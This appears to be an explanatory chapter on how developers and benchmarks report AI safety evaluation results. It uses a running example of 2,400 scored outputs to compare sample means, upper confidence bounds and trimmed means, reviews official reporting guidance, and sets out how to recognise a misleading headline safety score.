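The 2,400 outputs in the running example have a sample mean of 0.85, an upper confidence bound of 2.64 and a 1% trimmed mean of 0.011. All three figures are correct, and a developer could publish any of them as the model's safety score. To judge the model, readers also need to know how many outputs fell at each level of harm and when the testers chose the formula.

### What developers and benchmarks publish

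Developers publish many of their safety results in *system cards*, reports that accompany new models and cover many subjects separately. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has sections on biological threats, cybersecurity, harmlessness and the safety of AI agents, among others.

Some of the most prominent statements in a card are in words rather than numbers. In the summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with the previous model's. It also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. To weigh the second statement, a reader needs to know how many independent searches Anthropic made and how often such searches succeed against a model that does have such a jailbreak.

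OpenAI's study of replayed conversations reports rates per 100,000 messages and compares them with the rates after release. The AILuminate benchmark gives a less precise result. It converts its judges' marks into five grades, so two models can have the same grade but different numbers of severe failures.

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in them included exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents included the information about clustering needed to interpret such a count. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover system cards from the past year and a half.

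Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how even exact counts can mislead. According to Kaur, the card reports that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the total could be from 4 to 20, and the rate per response from 0.24% to 1.2%. The card mentions that one of the four prompts caused trouble in about half of its responses, which narrows the range only slightly. The rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive individual responses.

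Public benchmarks often have the same gaps. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but usually through disclaimers. Most give a single figure without a confidence interval, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues also recommend calling a benchmark's failure rate an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, because the rate describes particular prompts under particular conditions.

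Yu and colleagues' own test of mental-health advice shows why sample sizes are worth publishing. An automated judge agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 responses. Because they give the number of responses, a reader can calculate that the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 90%.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on reporting is mostly voluntary, and some of it is unfinished. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a first draft of its guide AI 800-2 in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyze and report results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

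In AI 800-3, its publication on statistical models (final, February 2026), NIST argues that evaluators should define the quantity they measure, choose a method that fits it and disclose their assumptions. A report on harm scores should therefore state whether its mean harm describes only the tested prompts or all prompts of that kind. The upper bound of 2.64 is for the mean over all prompts of that kind, and assumes that the testers drew their prompts independently at random.

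The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contributes to international guidance as part of a network of government institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document in July. In that document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to:

- define what they are measuring before they develop or run a test
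- record every change to the prompts or scoring rules, the reason for it and its effect on the results
- use the same scoring criteria and judges for every model
- compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample

Reading a representative sample of outputs works well for common failures, but it will usually miss rare ones, so testers also have to read the outputs that the judge flags.

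The network's document also refers to the European Union's stricter code of practice for general-purpose AI. An appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Reproducibility alone does not ensure that a score reflects rare severe failures, because a trimmed mean is highly reproducible precisely when it discards them.

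NIST is preparing further guidance. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for designing tests to suit a particular organisation, with comments due by 6 October. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about studies of *uplift*, which measure how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

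### Decisions to publish before the test

A tester who chooses the analysis after seeing the scores can greatly change how safe the model in the running example looks. Lowering the weight for severe failures from 1,000 to 24 reduces the sample mean of the same 2,400 outputs from 0.85 to 0.04. Their 1% trimmed mean is 0.011 under either weight. Each choice has a published precedent, so the tester could defend it.

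A developer can also repeat the test and publish only the best result. A single test has a 9% chance of finding no severe failures, but with three tests, the chance that at least one finds none is 25%. This selection also makes a confidence bound less reliable. If each of three tests has a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too low, the lowest of the three bounds is too low up to 14% of the time.

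Kaur recommends *pre-registration*, in which testers publish their plan before anyone decides whether to deploy the model. Medicine adopted this practice for drug trials after early approvals had treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Kaur's plan would cover the types of harm, the failure rates that the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. When harm scores vary in severity, the plan also needs:

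- a description and an example of each severity level, with its score and the maximum score
- the population of prompts and the number of answers to each
- the estimator, the method for the upper bound and δ
- the sample size or the rule for stopping
- the procedure for re-reading flagged outputs and settling disagreements
- the number of test runs, and how the testers will combine them

The plan should come before the test itself, because a tester who has seen the scores already knows which estimator gives the best result.

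Testers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as finding a kind of harm that their severity levels don't cover or a fault in the scoring software. They can then publish both the planned analysis and the revised one and explain the difference. Readers can see how much the change affected the result and, if the two analyses disagree, decide which to trust.

### Which details matter most

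Kaur provides a template with 22 fields for testers to complete for each model and each category of harm. The four most important are the unit of the test (a prompt, a response or a whole attack campaign), the number of units, the number of failures and the number of responses per prompt. With these, a reader can compute a confidence bound if the trials are independent, or notice that they probably aren't. Readers can't reliably recover these four fields from a percentage. The Claude 2 card would have avoided its ambiguity by giving the number of failures for both prompts and responses.

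The next most useful field is the success rate of the same procedure against a model known to be unsafe. Readers need this rate to interpret a failed attack. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the rate. For an automated judge, the equivalent figure is its sensitivity on known severe failures.

Kaur also asks for the effective sample size, which requires an estimate of the correlation between related trials. She warns against using it to compute an exact binomial bound, because that bound requires a whole number of independent trials. Testers whose prompts are related should publish the exact bound computed from the actual counts and a second bound from a model of the clustering.

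The template also has a field for the strongest claim that the test supports. A developer whose model produces no harmful answers to 520 prompts may still be concerned about failures that occur once in 10,000 outputs. Kaur advises the developer to report that the failure rate is at most about one in 174, not just that the test found no harmful outputs. If a failure is too rare for any affordable test, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

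The template classifies each trial only as harmful or harmless. For scores with severity levels, testers also have to report the number of outputs at each level, the score for each level, the maximum score and the number of false flags. Readers who disagree with the scores for the levels can then apply their own to the counts.

Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, access date, system prompt, judge version and scoring instructions. They also suggest adding a safety margin to benchmark results, as engineers do, to allow for risks that the test doesn't cover. Testers who add a margin should also publish the result without it, so that readers can separate the calculated bound from the judgement about how large the margin should be.

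### A full report and a misleading one

Here is a full report for the running example. The details about prompts, checks and individual failures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the mean harm of one answer below 1? |
| Plan | The testers published it before the test and followed it without changes. |
| Sample | 2,400 prompts, drawn independently at random from recent user requests, with one answer to each. The plan fixed this number, and the testers ran the test once. |
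| Harmless answers (score 0) | 2,350 |
| Mild failures (score 1) | 48 |
| Severe failures (score 1,000) | 2, or 0.083%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 0.26%. |
| Sample mean | 0.85, of which severe failures contribute 0.83 |
| Upper bound on mean harm | 2.64 with 95% confidence, by Gaffke's method, for a maximum score of 1,000 |
| Typical answer | Median 0, 1% trimmed mean 0.011. Neither figure reflects the severe failures. |
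| Flagged answers | The judge flagged 14 answers as severe. Two experts read all 14, confirmed 2 and corrected the scores of the other 12. |
| Missed failures | The judge caught 90 of 100 known severe failures. Experts also read 300 random answers that the judge had not flagged and found no severe failure, so up to 1% of such answers could still be severe. |
| First severe failure | Usable instructions for making a toxic gas, in reply to a question about safe storage. The model gave a severe answer again in 9 of 20 repeats. |
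| Second severe failure | Advice to a user with symptoms of a heart attack to wait until morning. The model gave no severe answer in 20 repeats. |
| Conclusion | The test does not show that mean harm is below 1. |

The upper bound covers only the failures that the judge can recognise. If the judge misses a tenth of severe failures, the bound on the true mean harm is about 2.9. A careful report would include this figure too, with a note that the judge's sensitivity is an estimate.

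The descriptions of the two severe failures give readers information that an average can't. The first prompt often causes severe answers, so the developer can investigate it and test similar prompts. The second failure may be much rarer, although 20 repeats without a severe answer are compatible with a rate of up to 14% for that prompt. The repeats help explain the failures but don't enter the estimate of mean harm, since the testers chose those prompts because they had failed. The descriptions also let readers question the scores. A reader who thinks the second failure deserves a score of 100 can recalculate the sample mean as 0.48.

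Some descriptions of failures would help attackers. In those cases, the public report can give the type of harm and its severity, and the developer can show the full conversation to an independent evaluator.

Now suppose the developer publishes this instead:

> The model has a robust harm score of 0.019 on a scale that runs to 1,000, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.024. More than 99.9% of its answers were free of severe harm. Experts also read 300 randomly chosen answers that had passed screening and found no severe failures.

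Every figure comes from the same 2,400 outputs. The robust score is the trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest scores, and the interval comes from the scores that remain. A reader who has never seen the full report can still find several warning signs:

- There are no counts. "More than 99.9%" could describe 2 severe failures in 2,400 answers or 900 in a million.
- The only score is a robust one. One answer with a score of 1,000 adds at least 0.42 to the sample mean of 2,400 answers. If a developer acknowledges even one such failure but reports a score of 0.019, the formula has removed or shrunk it.
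- The interval is too narrow. Even if all 2,400 answers were harmless, a valid 95% upper bound based only on the maximum score would be at least 1.25, or about three times the maximum score divided by the number of answers. An interval that ends at 0.024 depends on some further assumption about the answers that the test did not sample.
- The report of no severe failures has no upper limit, although 300 clean answers still allow a rate of up to 1%. The experts also read only answers that the judge had already passed.
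- The developer does not explain when or why it chose the estimator. A reader can look for a dated plan, or check whether the developer's previous report used a different formula.

None of these signs proves that the developer meant to mislead. Someone who learned to remove outliers from noisy laboratory data might write the same paragraph in good faith. In either case, the remedy is to ask the developer for the counts.

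### The case for one headline number

Buyers, journalists and regulators often compare many models, and few will read a table for each. If a benchmark doesn't provide a ranking, someone else may make one from whatever numbers are easiest to find. This is a good reason to publish a headline number, but it should not reward developers for testing too little or ignoring severe failures.

Reporting the sample mean can reward developers for running small tests. A developer who tests the running example on 500 outputs has a 61% chance of finding no severe failures and reporting a mean harm of about 0.02. The upper confidence bound for that result is about 6, compared with 1.27 for a test of 2,400 outputs without severe failures. If the benchmark fixes the severity scale and δ, developers can expect to lower the upper bound only by making the model safer or testing it more. The upper bound is therefore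 the better headline figure when developers choose their own sample sizes.

When a benchmark's operators test every model on the same number of outputs, the upper bound and the sample mean usually rank the models in almost the same order. The upper bound still has an advantage, because it lets readers see when a test is too small to compare the models on severe harm. If no model has a severe failure, all the bounds will be a little above 1.25 and the ranking will depend on mild failures.

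Readers can still infer differences that aren't real from any single number. A model with 2 severe failures in 2,400 answers has an upper bound of 2.64 and one with 5 has a bound of about 4.4, but a difference that large could easily be due to chance. The operators can put such models in the same tier and print the counts next to each score on one line of the leaderboard, for example "mean harm at most 2.64; 2 severe failures in 2,400 answers".
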